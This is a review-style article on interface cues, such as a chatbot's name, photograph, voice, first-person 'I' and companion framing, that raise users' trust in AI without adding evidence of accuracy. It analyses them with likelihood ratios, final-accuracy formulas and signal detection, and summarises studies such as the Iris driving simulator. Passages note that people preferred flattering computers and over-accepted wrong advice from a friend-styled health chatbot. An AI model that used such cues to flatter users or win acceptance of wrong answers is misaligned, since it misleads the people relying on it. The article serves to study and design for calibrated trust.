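# Interface cues that raise trust in an AI system without adding evidence of its accuracy

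## What it means for a cue to add no evidence

Most people who use an AI system have no direct way to check how often it is right. They see its answer along with features the designers added, such as a name, a picture, a tone of voice, a logo or a few lines of reasoning. Some of these features help users judge whether to accept the answer, but others increase trust without giving any information about the system's accuracy. Researchers began studying such features in earnest in the early 2000s, when they wanted to know why people believed websites. They now study them in chatbots, medical decision tools and automated financial advisers.

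A name is about the simplest example. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, built a chatbot that gave investment advice and labelled it "bot#156" for some participants and "David" for others. Suppose such a chatbot recommends the same fund, in the same words, under each label. The recommendation is exactly as good or as bad either way. An investor who follows David but would have ignored bot#156 has acted on something that has no bearing on whether the advice is sound. (Whether many investors would actually do this is an empirical question.)

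### Trust, reliance, reliability and warrant

Trust is a user's attitude or expectation that a system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists most often understand trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Some philosophers think people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires a trustee with motives such as goodwill and software has no motives. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as social agents anyway, so the attitude is worth studying whatever it is called.

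Reliance means accepting the system's output, following it, or giving it weight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and distinguishes this from the difficulty of telling good recommendations from bad ones. Reliability is how often the system's outputs are correct, or how close they come to being correct. Warrant is how strongly the available evidence of reliability supports relying on the system.

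Trust in a system and reliance on it often differ. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that a person may trust a system and still do the task alone because the stakes are high, or may follow a system they do not trust because they are short of time. Whether reliance is warranted also depends on how well the user could do without help. In one of their examples, a novice might sensibly accept a diagnostic tool that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who outperforms it might require 95%. Reliability can also vary between groups of patients. If a skin-cancer classifier is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, a patient with light skin has more reason to rely on it than a patient with dark skin who has the same standards.

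### The likelihood ratio

An evidence-free cue is a feature that is equally likely to appear whether the answer is good or bad. In symbols:

P(cue | correct) / P(cue | incorrect) = 1

The quantity on the left is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, someone who notices a cue should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio. If a system is right 70% of the time, the odds that any given answer is right are 7 to 3. If the name David appears above every answer, a user is certain to see it whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3.

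Calibrated confidence, meaning wording that becomes more tentative as the system becomes more likely to be wrong, does add evidence. If a phrase like "I'm not certain" appeared on 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio would be one quarter. Seeing the phrase would then lower the odds that the answer is right from 7:3 to 7:12, or from a 70% chance to about 37%.

Any feature that stays the same across all of a system's answers has a ratio of 1 in this sense, automatically. That covers names, logos, voices and titles. But such features can still differ between systems, and for that one needs a ratio with systems in place of answers:

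P(cue | reliable system) / P(cue | unreliable system)

A cue can provide system-level evidence, which bears on whether this system is better than others, without providing answer-level evidence, which bears on whether a particular answer is right. The reverse is also possible. Suppose auditors grant a certificate to 60% of accurate diagnostic tools and 20% of inaccurate ones. The certificate then triples the odds that a tool is accurate, but it doesn't help users identify which of the tool's diagnoses are wrong. The value of a confidence score beside each answer may help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but the presence of a score isn't evidence that the system is better than others, because any developer can display one.

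Someone who learns from a real certificate that a tool is better than they thought should accept more of its outputs. Unless they can pick out the errors, they will also accept more wrong outputs, and that isn't a mistake on their part. So if people accept more wrong answers after seeing a cue, that alone doesn't prove they misread it. One also has to know whether better systems are more likely to have the cue.

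### How cues work on users

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) proposed a model called MATCH, which describes how users come to judge an AI's real qualities. Users should base their trust on the AI's ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, and the integrity of its process. They can't observe these qualities, so they rely on cues from the content the AI generates, from information about the system such as accuracy figures and documentation, and from the design of the interaction.

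Users process these cues either systematically, by examining the information carefully, or heuristically, by applying a mental shortcut. Common shortcuts include following an authority, assuming that machines are more dependable than people, and associating a system's ability to explain itself with competence. Drawing on persuasion research, Liao and Sundar argue that people fall back on shortcuts when they lack the ability or motivation to assess a system carefully. They don't think this is always bad. Following an authority is a good rule when the authority has actually audited the product.

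Liao and Sundar give designers a checklist for deciding whether a cue is "warranted". The creator must use the cue truthfully, it must be relevant, meaning that it reflects one of the AI's underlying qualities, and it must lead its intended audience to a well-calibrated judgment of that quality. They apply the checklist to an imaginary symptom-checking app, HealthChecker, which has a sleek look and collects symptoms through a chatbot. Both features raise patients' trust but fail on relevance because neither reflects the quality of the diagnoses. The app also shows which symptoms led to a diagnosis. A doctor can reason about that display, but a patient may notice only that the app has an explanation. The same display can therefore be warranted for the doctor but not for the patient, whereas a cue's likelihood ratio does not depend on its audience.

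Liao and Sundar also want the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as audit trails, certification and thorough documentation. They take the idea from theories of costly signalling in biology, where a signal stays honest because animals that lack the quality can't produce it. The idea is good, but their definition of expense is too broad, because it counts any investment of time, development work or infrastructure. Such investment changes the likelihood ratio only if the cue is harder to obtain for a poor system than for a good one. An audit meets that condition when bad systems tend to fail it, but a handsome interface doesn't, because a rich company can buy one for a bad model. A truthful accuracy figure is highly informative even though it costs almost nothing to display. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that the link between expense and honesty needs more work, and that costly cues could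 drive out small firms.

Schlicker and colleagues cover similar ground with their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which gives a finer account of where a judgment can go wrong. They separate a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness and place cues between the two. How well perception matches reality depends on four things:

- relevance: how closely the cue goes with actual trustworthiness
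- availability: whether the user has access to it
- detection: whether the user notices it
- utilisation: whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight

The quality of a system's training data is highly relevant, but users usually can't see it, and any information about it may be behind a link that hardly anyone notices. Users can also give the wrong weight to evidence they do notice. Schlicker and colleagues cite findings that lay users give more weight to a few of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale test results. An evidence-free cue has no relevance, but it is always on screen, easy to notice, and quick to influence the user. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of humanlike design, which a developer can apply to any system regardless of what the system can do. They treat a brand's popularity as a weak cue that still carries some evidence.

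They add that one person's opinion of a system becomes a cue for the next person, so judgments spread. A colleague's recommendation can therefore reflect trust that began with a cue that gave no evidence of accuracy.

Schlicker and colleagues built their model on older psychological theories of how people judge one another, which suggest why people respond to cues that add no evidence. Nobody can see another person's intelligence or extraversion directly, so observers infer these traits from speech, clothes and behaviour. The inference often works because, among humans, the outward sign and the hidden trait tend to have a common cause. Someone who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and someone with a medical title has usually spent years earning it. A software designer can set the outward sign without changing the system's accuracy, which removes the common cause, but people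 still judge by the sign. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people form impressions of competence and character from minimal cues, often automatically, and do the same with AI. Irrelevant features such as good looks also mislead people about other people.

### Testing a cue

A cue that adds no evidence is harmless if users ignore it. To test whether it does harm, researchers need to observe what users do and count correct and incorrect answers separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Most of the relevant information is in three numbers. Acceptance when right is the share of the system's correct outputs that users accept. Acceptance when wrong is the share of its incorrect outputs that they accept. The acceptance gap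 is the first share minus the second.

A crossed design varies both the cue and the system's correctness so that researchers can separate their effects. If every answer in an experiment is correct, any cue that raises acceptance looks helpful, and if every answer is wrong, the same cue looks harmful. Liao and Sundar similarly urge researchers to study cues at different levels of model trustworthiness, as earlier researchers compared design features on credible and less credible websites. Researchers can then test whether a cue is empty by checking whether it raises reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

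*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of a cue that adds no evidence. In the study, 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars in Germany were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI. The AI assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately, then gave an overall verdict based on both. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, while the other half also saw the two partial assessments and could tell whether they agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning that it gave participants no evidence about whether the overall verdict was right.

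Participants treated agreement between the partial assessments as evidence, although it was uninformative. On cars where the assessments agreed, displaying them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%, so the gap between the two shrank from 8.3 points to 5.0. Where the assessments disagreed, displaying them changed almost nothing. The experiment doesn't show that participants were foolish to use the cue, because nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative, they got no feedback, and in real systems disagreement between parts can predict errors. The figures for wrong advice rest on only eight cars with agreeing assessments, so they are less reliable than the number of participants suggests.

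The gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice can fall below zero. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a trial with community health workers in India. On clear-cut questions, workers accepted 75% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, a gap of −15 points. This gap is labeled "calibrated trust" in the paper. The rise in overreliance compared with a neutral chatbot was statistically significant, but the fall in the gap was not (p = 0.095).

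*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that a user's agreement with the AI is not informative about reliance if the user would have given the same answer anyway. Some experiments therefore ask users for an answer, show them the AI's, and then let them revise their own. When the two answers differ, researchers can see whether users switch to the AI's answer when it is right and whether they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong.

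A trust questionnaire can't replace a crossed design because it gives a single score for the whole system. If average trust rises from four to five on a seven-point scale, users may be accepting more right answers, more wrong answers, or more of both. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, doctors with higher trust scores switched more often to the AI's correct advice, but they also stuck less often to their own correct judgment when the AI was wrong. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance.

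People can also judge an assistant's reliability accurately and still be persuaded by it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants interacted with an assistant that was often wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a helpful assistant, and estimated fairly well how often it was wrong. It still persuaded them more often than chance on the final trial. Everett and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of moral advice, where people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but changed their judgments about as much in response to either.

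It is also unclear what a higher trust score measures. Liao and Sundar suggest that transparency features may raise users' confidence in a system's intentions or process without changing their view of its ability. A user could then give the system a higher trust score and still judge sensibly when to follow it.

### What extra acceptance does to accuracy

Even a cue that adds no evidence can improve decisions, because it may lead people to rely more on a system that is more accurate than they are. To see when this happens, suppose a cue raises the share of correct AI answers that users accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 70%. Users who reject the AI's answer use their own, and their unaided accuracy (how often they are right without the system's output) is 40%, whether or not the AI is right.

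| | Without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance when right | 80% | 90% |
| Acceptance when wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Acceptance gap | 30 points | 20 points |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Final accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time | 47.2% | 44.8% |

Write q for the AI's accuracy, u for unaided accuracy, and R and W for acceptance when right and when wrong. A user ends up correct by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and then getting there alone, or by rejecting a wrong answer and then getting there alone:

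final accuracy = q·R + q·(1 − R)·u + (1 − q)·(1 − W)·u

For the 70% system without the cue, this comes to 0.56 + 0.056 + 0.06, or 67.6%. With the cue it is 0.63 + 0.028 + 0.036, or 69.4%. Subtracting the general formula without the cue from the formula with it leaves a short rule, in which ΔR and ΔW are the rises in acceptance when right and when wrong:

change = q·ΔR·(1 − u) − (1 − q)·ΔW·u

Extra acceptance helps when the AI is right and the user would have been wrong, hurts when the AI is wrong and the user would have been right, and otherwise makes no difference. In the example, the gains and losses balance when the AI is right about 57% of the time, so the cue helps on average above that level and hurts below it. If a cue raises both acceptance rates equally, accuracy rises when the AI is more accurate than the user and falls when the AI is less accurate.

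Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use an algebraically identical formula for final accuracy in *Beyond AI advice*. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. At these rates, a cue that raised acceptance by ten percentage points in both groups would gain 2.1 points of accuracy and lose 1.3, for a net improvement of only 0.8 points.

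The example assumes that users are equally good on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, but cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues simulated bringing in a second person, unaided by the AI, to settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. If users would have failed on those cases anyway, accepting the AI's error reduces their accuracy less, so the loss term is smaller. The rule also counts every mistake as equally bad, although a missed cancer and a false alarm can cause very different amounts of harm.

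The rule also depends on how an experiment counts acceptance. In tasks with two options, researchers often count any final answer that matches the AI's. A user who rejects a wrong answer is then always right, so the rule shortens to q·ΔR − (1 − q)·ΔW. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so the rises in acceptance of 9.2 points for right answers and 12.5 points for wrong ones predict a gain of 3.8 points in accuracy. Mishra and colleagues observed the same gain on cars with agreeing assessments. Their participants made better decisions on average, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

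### Readiness to accept and ability to discriminate

An acceptance rate depends both on how well users tell right answers from wrong ones and on how willing they are to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each answer seems more or less plausible to the user, right answers seem more plausible on average, and the user accepts everything above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between right and wrong answers on this scale of plausibility. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A user can accept more answers by lowering the threshold without getting any better at telling right from wrong.

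The calculation of d′ needs only the two acceptance rates:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(acceptance when right) − Φ⁻¹(acceptance when wrong)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, with a small correction for people who score 0% or 100%, where Φ⁻¹ becomes infinite.

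In the worked example, d′ is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84, without the cue and 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76, with it, so discrimination falls slightly. The criterion, which is minus the average of the same two numbers, changes much more, from about −0.42 to −0.90. A lower criterion means users are readier to accept, so this is the cue's main effect. If d′ had stayed at 0.84 while acceptance when the system was right rose to 90%, acceptance when it was wrong would still have risen from 50% to about 67%, so readiness alone accounts for roughly 17 of the 20 extra percentage points.

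This calculation also shows that the acceptance gap can narrow because users accept nearly everything. With d′ fixed at 0.84, the gap would have narrowed from 30 points to about 23 even though users could spot errors as well as before.

The used-car figures follow the same pattern. On cars with agreeing assessments, d′ works out to about 0.23 without the display and 0.17 with it, while the criterion drops from −0.43 to −0.76. Participants could barely tell good advice from bad even without the display, and the display mostly made them more likely to accept advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that such a shift can fail to show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Participants in that study were about equally accurate under different interface designs, but they required less evidence when the design showed a recommendation first.

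Whether a lower threshold for accepting an AI's answer helps depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Berger and colleagues found that people in their datasets were, overall, too reluctant to take advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In one dataset, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI. In another, they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88% of the time, against 84% for the AI. If a cue that adds no evidence made people ten percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, whether or not it was right, and if human and AI errors were independent, accuracy would rise by about 3.6 points on the hotel reviews and fall by about 0.4 on the book reviews.

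## Humanlike names, faces and voices

In the 1990s, long before chatbots became common, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues tested whether people apply social rules to machines. According to *Talking body*, a study of artificial agents with bodies and voices, people thought better of a computer when the experimenters labelled it a teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of self-help programmes on the web, reports that people also liked a computer more when it praised other computers than when it praised itself.

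Nass and colleagues summed up their theory as "computers are social actors". They argued that people respond socially to any machine that shows social cues, without deliberating and even if they don't believe the machine is a person.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the theory's original 1990s experiment with desktop computers and found that participants no longer treated the computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and have stronger social cues. That is a reasonable guess, but the 1990s desktop results can't show whether it is right.

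### From a social cue to reliance

The usual account of how these cues raise reliance is a chain:

social cue → perceived humanness → perceived competence or goodwill → trust → reliance

A cue such as a voice makes an AI system seem humanlike, so the user credits it with a mind, and therefore with competence or good intentions. This raises the user's trust, which in turn increases reliance on the system. Some versions of this explanation add social presence, the sense that someone responsive is there. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* places social presence directly after the cue.

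Each link in the causal chain from the cue to trust needs its own test, but most experiments test only one or two. If the relationships are linear, the cue's effect on trust is the product of the effects along the chain, so two modest effects produce a very small one.

### The car called Iris

The best-known experiment on how humanlike cues affect trust is a driving-simulator study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). They reasoned that people expect a thinking agent to control its actions better than a mindless one, just as patients prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one. A self-driving car that seems to have a mind should therefore seem to drive better.

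Researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to three groups. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter read a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. The third group had the same self-driving car, but it had a name, Iris, and a female gender, and a recorded human voice delivered the script instead of the experimenter. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

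| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (standardised) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame placed on the car and its makers (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Share of time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

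Drivers of a self-driving car named Iris scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on overall trust than drivers of a nameless self-driving car. The score combined eight questionnaire items with two measures of calmness during a crash, heart rate and how startled people looked on video, which the researchers counted as behavioural trust. The difference on calmness alone was 0.68 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two cars (p = 0.14).

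It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the name, gender and voice were introduced together and the voice also replaced a live experimenter. A car that announces what is about to happen on the road appears to be sensing the road, which is a fair reason to think it drives well. The experimenter's announcements gave drivers no such reason. Part of the cue may therefore have given drivers some evidence of how well the car drives.

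The measure of a "humanlike mind" has a similar problem. Participants rated how intelligent the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route, all of which a good self-driving car needs to do. Waytz and colleagues found that these ratings statistically accounted for the effect on trust, but that may only mean that people trust a car more when they think it drives well.

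The experiment did not vary how well the self-driving car drove, and it hardly touched reliance. The closest measure was how long drivers looked away from the road, and there Iris made no difference. (General Motors paid for part of the research, which is worth knowing but doesn't explain any of this.)

### Names and photographs

To separate the effect of a chatbot's name from that of other cues, Reani and colleagues varied three features of an investment chatbot in a 2×2×2 design: its name ("bot#156" or "David"), its picture (a computer or a photograph of a man) and its communication style (machinelike, or friendly with small talk and pauses). The 1,256 participants, nearly all of them American, each received an investment recommendation from one of the eight versions, then rated how humanlike the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its advice would be to follow.

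Calling the chatbot David raised its perceived humanness by only 0.007 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised it by 0.20 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, a borderline result (p = 0.050). Humanlike style had the largest effect, at 0.29 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. The chatbot with all three humanlike features scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machinelike one.

None of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, or affective trust, which concerns warmth and care. But people who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues work indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human.

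A humanlike style may raise trust by making a chatbot seem more human, but any such effect is probably tiny. The eight designs together explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanness. Differences between people accounted for some of the rest, and someone who is fond of AI may well rate a chatbot as both humanlike and trustworthy whatever its name is, which would link the two ratings even if neither affected the other. Each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust. Even if that whole association is causal, a humanlike style, which raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points, should raise cognitive trust by only about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.218). An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.14 points or more, so the null result on trust doesn't rule out an effect this small.

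The pattern varied with participants' self-rated financial knowledge. Among those who rated it low, finding the chatbot more humanlike went with more cognitive trust, which in turn went with seeing less risk in the advice. This indirect association was −0.093 points of perceived risk for each point of humanness. It was weaker, at −0.060, among those who rated their knowledge high. (The paper's abstract describes it as positive for this group, but the reported estimate is negative.) This group also showed a direct association of +0.161 between humanness and perceived risk. The two sum to about +0.10, so on balance the more humanlike these participants found the chatbot, the riskier its advice seemed to them. The same sum is about −0.05 for those who rated their knowledge low.

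Users who rated their own knowledge higher reported slightly more cognitive trust in the chatbot and noticeably more affective trust. These are all measures of attitudes. Nobody had to invest anything, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the recommendation.

A much broader experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked them what had made it seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness.

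The researchers then used those observations to design chatbots for another 2,400 people in six countries. One set of changes gave the chatbot a local human name, a human emoji, informal language and variable response times. Another made it warmer and more sociable. Together, the two sets raised ratings of humanness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly raise ratings of intelligence or competence. According to the abstract, humanlike design increased perceived humanness in all the countries sampled. However, the increase for the full combination was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan.

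Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that humanlike chatbot designs did not raise trust uniformly, and that designs which raised it in one country could lower it in another. They measured trust with questionnaires and with a game in which a player decides how much real money to hand to a partner who may or may not give some back. The game measures behaviour, but handing over money is quite different from accepting a chatbot's answer, and the study did not vary the accuracy of what the chatbot said.

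### Speech

There is better evidence that speech changes what people believe than that names do. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, and half of the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

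Participants who heard the voice rated the system as slightly more humanlike, by less than one point on a scale that runs to 25, and its answers as more accurate. The effect on accuracy ratings was stronger for health and weaker for medication and careers. The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The harm may be limited if people remain as likely to check answers, but participants only reported what they would do. The experiment also did not compare right and wrong answers, so it can't show which ones the voice made seem more accurate.

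Cohn and colleagues recommend that designers use a voice only when the model is confident that its information is accurate. Under this rule, the voice would become evidence that an answer was right, provided the model's confidence tracked its accuracy.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that included wrong answers. The 1,222 participants received short passages of general knowledge. Some watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking the passages, some watched ChatGPT type them out, and some read them as static text in the style of Wikipedia. The words were the same in each format. Half of each participant's passages were accurate and half contained errors, some of which anyone could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one passage advised people who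 meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

In both experiments, listeners were worse than readers of static text at telling accurate passages from flawed ones. People who read the typed-out chatbot did significantly worse than readers of static text in the second experiment but not in the first. Removing the brand names made no difference.

Social presence, the sense of human company, doesn't fully explain the voice's credibility. On a seven-point scale of social presence, the static text scored about 2.5, the voice 3.3 to 3.4 and the typed-out chatbot 3.5 to 3.7. Yet in the first experiment, participants found the typed-out chatbot less credible than the voice. Ease of processing doesn't explain this difference either, since participants found the voice harder to process than either kind of text.

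A likelier explanation for part of the effect is that listeners can't go back over a sentence. If so, speech makes users worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, because it removes a way of checking them. A name above a written answer doesn't make the answer harder to check, so if the name has any effect, it probably just makes users more willing to accept answers, whether or not they are accurate. Anderl and colleagues think that both listening and the conversational format contribute, but they warn that their analysis of causes is correlational.

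Participants rated how credible the passages were, not whether they accepted them. They found the passages more credible when an agent delivered them, but when asked about the sources in general, they called online encyclopedias the most trustworthy.

*From Delays to Densities* (2024) compared speech, text and charts as ways of presenting uncertain forecasts to participants deciding whether to salt roads. Participants trusted the spoken forecasts most. They also salted less often after hearing them, and so took more risk than people who saw charts. A follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), combined speech or text with a second form of presentation. Speech no longer had an advantage in trust, although participants who heard it were still slightly more confident in their decisions (85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). The voice's pitch, speed and gender had no detectable effect on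 trust. Both studies measured attitudes and decisions, but neither compared correct with incorrect advice.

### Saying "I"

Chatbots often refer to themselves, though how often depends on the model. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that first-person pronouns were far more common than the other behaviours by which chatbots present themselves as persons. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) asked four models who was in the wrong in everyday quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Flash used words such as "I" and "we" in 84% of its answers, and GPT-4.1 Mini in 12%. Yet by their measure, GPT-4.1 Mini had the most humanlike style of the four and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. A developer could therefore remove first-person pronouns and leave most of the humanlike impression in place. Ayad and Mitra analysed only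 the models' text, not how users responded to it.

Cohn and colleagues tested the pronoun "I" on users by beginning each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording had no effect on how humanlike or trustworthy the system seemed overall. With "I", participants rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" suggests an expert in the first case and just an opinion in the second. Because the experiment covered five topics and several ratings, the opposite effects in two topics could also be partly due to chance. The researchers add that people may have stopped noticing a phrase that opened every answer. A chatbot that talks about itself throughout a conversation uses the cue more heavily and might have a stronger effect.

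### Describing AI as a person or a companion

Critics of humanlike language often worry more about how companies and journalists describe AI than about the interface. Experiments on such descriptions have mostly found little effect. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) compared humanlike and plain descriptions of products and found that the humanlike wording did not raise trust overall.

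Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read seven or eight pages of journalism and other explanatory writing about AI. A passage on language models referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and to the mechanisms behind them in the other. The researchers compared 13 measures of opinion before and after reading, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. On 12 measures, the combined data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result on the other was inconclusive.

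The null result is more convincing because the same experiment could detect changes in opinion. A separate group, 97 of the 815 participants in the final sample, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and afterwards had a markedly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But the experiment did not measure whether people trusted or relied on an AI's answers. It shows that describing AI in humanlike terms barely changes general opinions after one sitting, which is only indirect evidence about the effect of a chatbot's name or voice.

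Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models than everyone else did (2.76 versus 2.40 on a seven-point scale). But they did not trust the models' output more. Their average trust was 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video.

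Nine months later the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct and half contradicted themselves, with all four combinations included. Few studies in this literature combine a crossed design with a behavioural measure. The companion video again made people see more of a mind in the models, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% of the time after no video. The estimates are imprecise enough that a difference of a few points in either direction remains possible.

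Participants matched 71% of Theta's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer, and they suggest that some participants held mistaken beliefs that matched Theta's errors. In their main analysis, they didn't test whether any video changed acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones.

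The machine video's one effect was to make people more reluctant to accept answers that contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues see this as useful vigilance, and outside the laboratory it probably is. In this experiment, though, self-contradictory answers were correct as often as consistent ones, so spotting a contradiction did not help people judge which answers were right.

### Minds, competence and advice

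People can see more of a mind in a system without relying on it more, perhaps because "mind" covers at least two things. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups: intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change their own.

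People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience took it slightly less often. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they were not more likely to take its advice. Questionnaire answers alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it.

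The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When it differed from their own answer, they switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, they switched to roughly 60% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones. They could hardly tell right advice from wrong, so the intelligence they saw in ChatGPT seems to have mainly affected how readily they accepted the advice.

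In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found a similar split across more than 2,000 conversations. Perceived competence predicted trust and usefulness but not how humanlike the model seemed, while warmth predicted all three.

These results suggest a weak link between humanlike design and taking a chatbot's advice. Humanlike design makes a chatbot seem more human, but in the ten-country study it did not make it seem more competent, and taking advice is associated with perceived competence. The evidence is piecemeal, because the studies that measured advice-taking didn't vary the chatbot's design, and most of those that varied the design didn't measure advice-taking. Perceived intelligence was also not randomly assigned, so good experiences with ChatGPT may have led people both to think it intelligent and to follow its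 advice.

### Could humanlike design help people understand?

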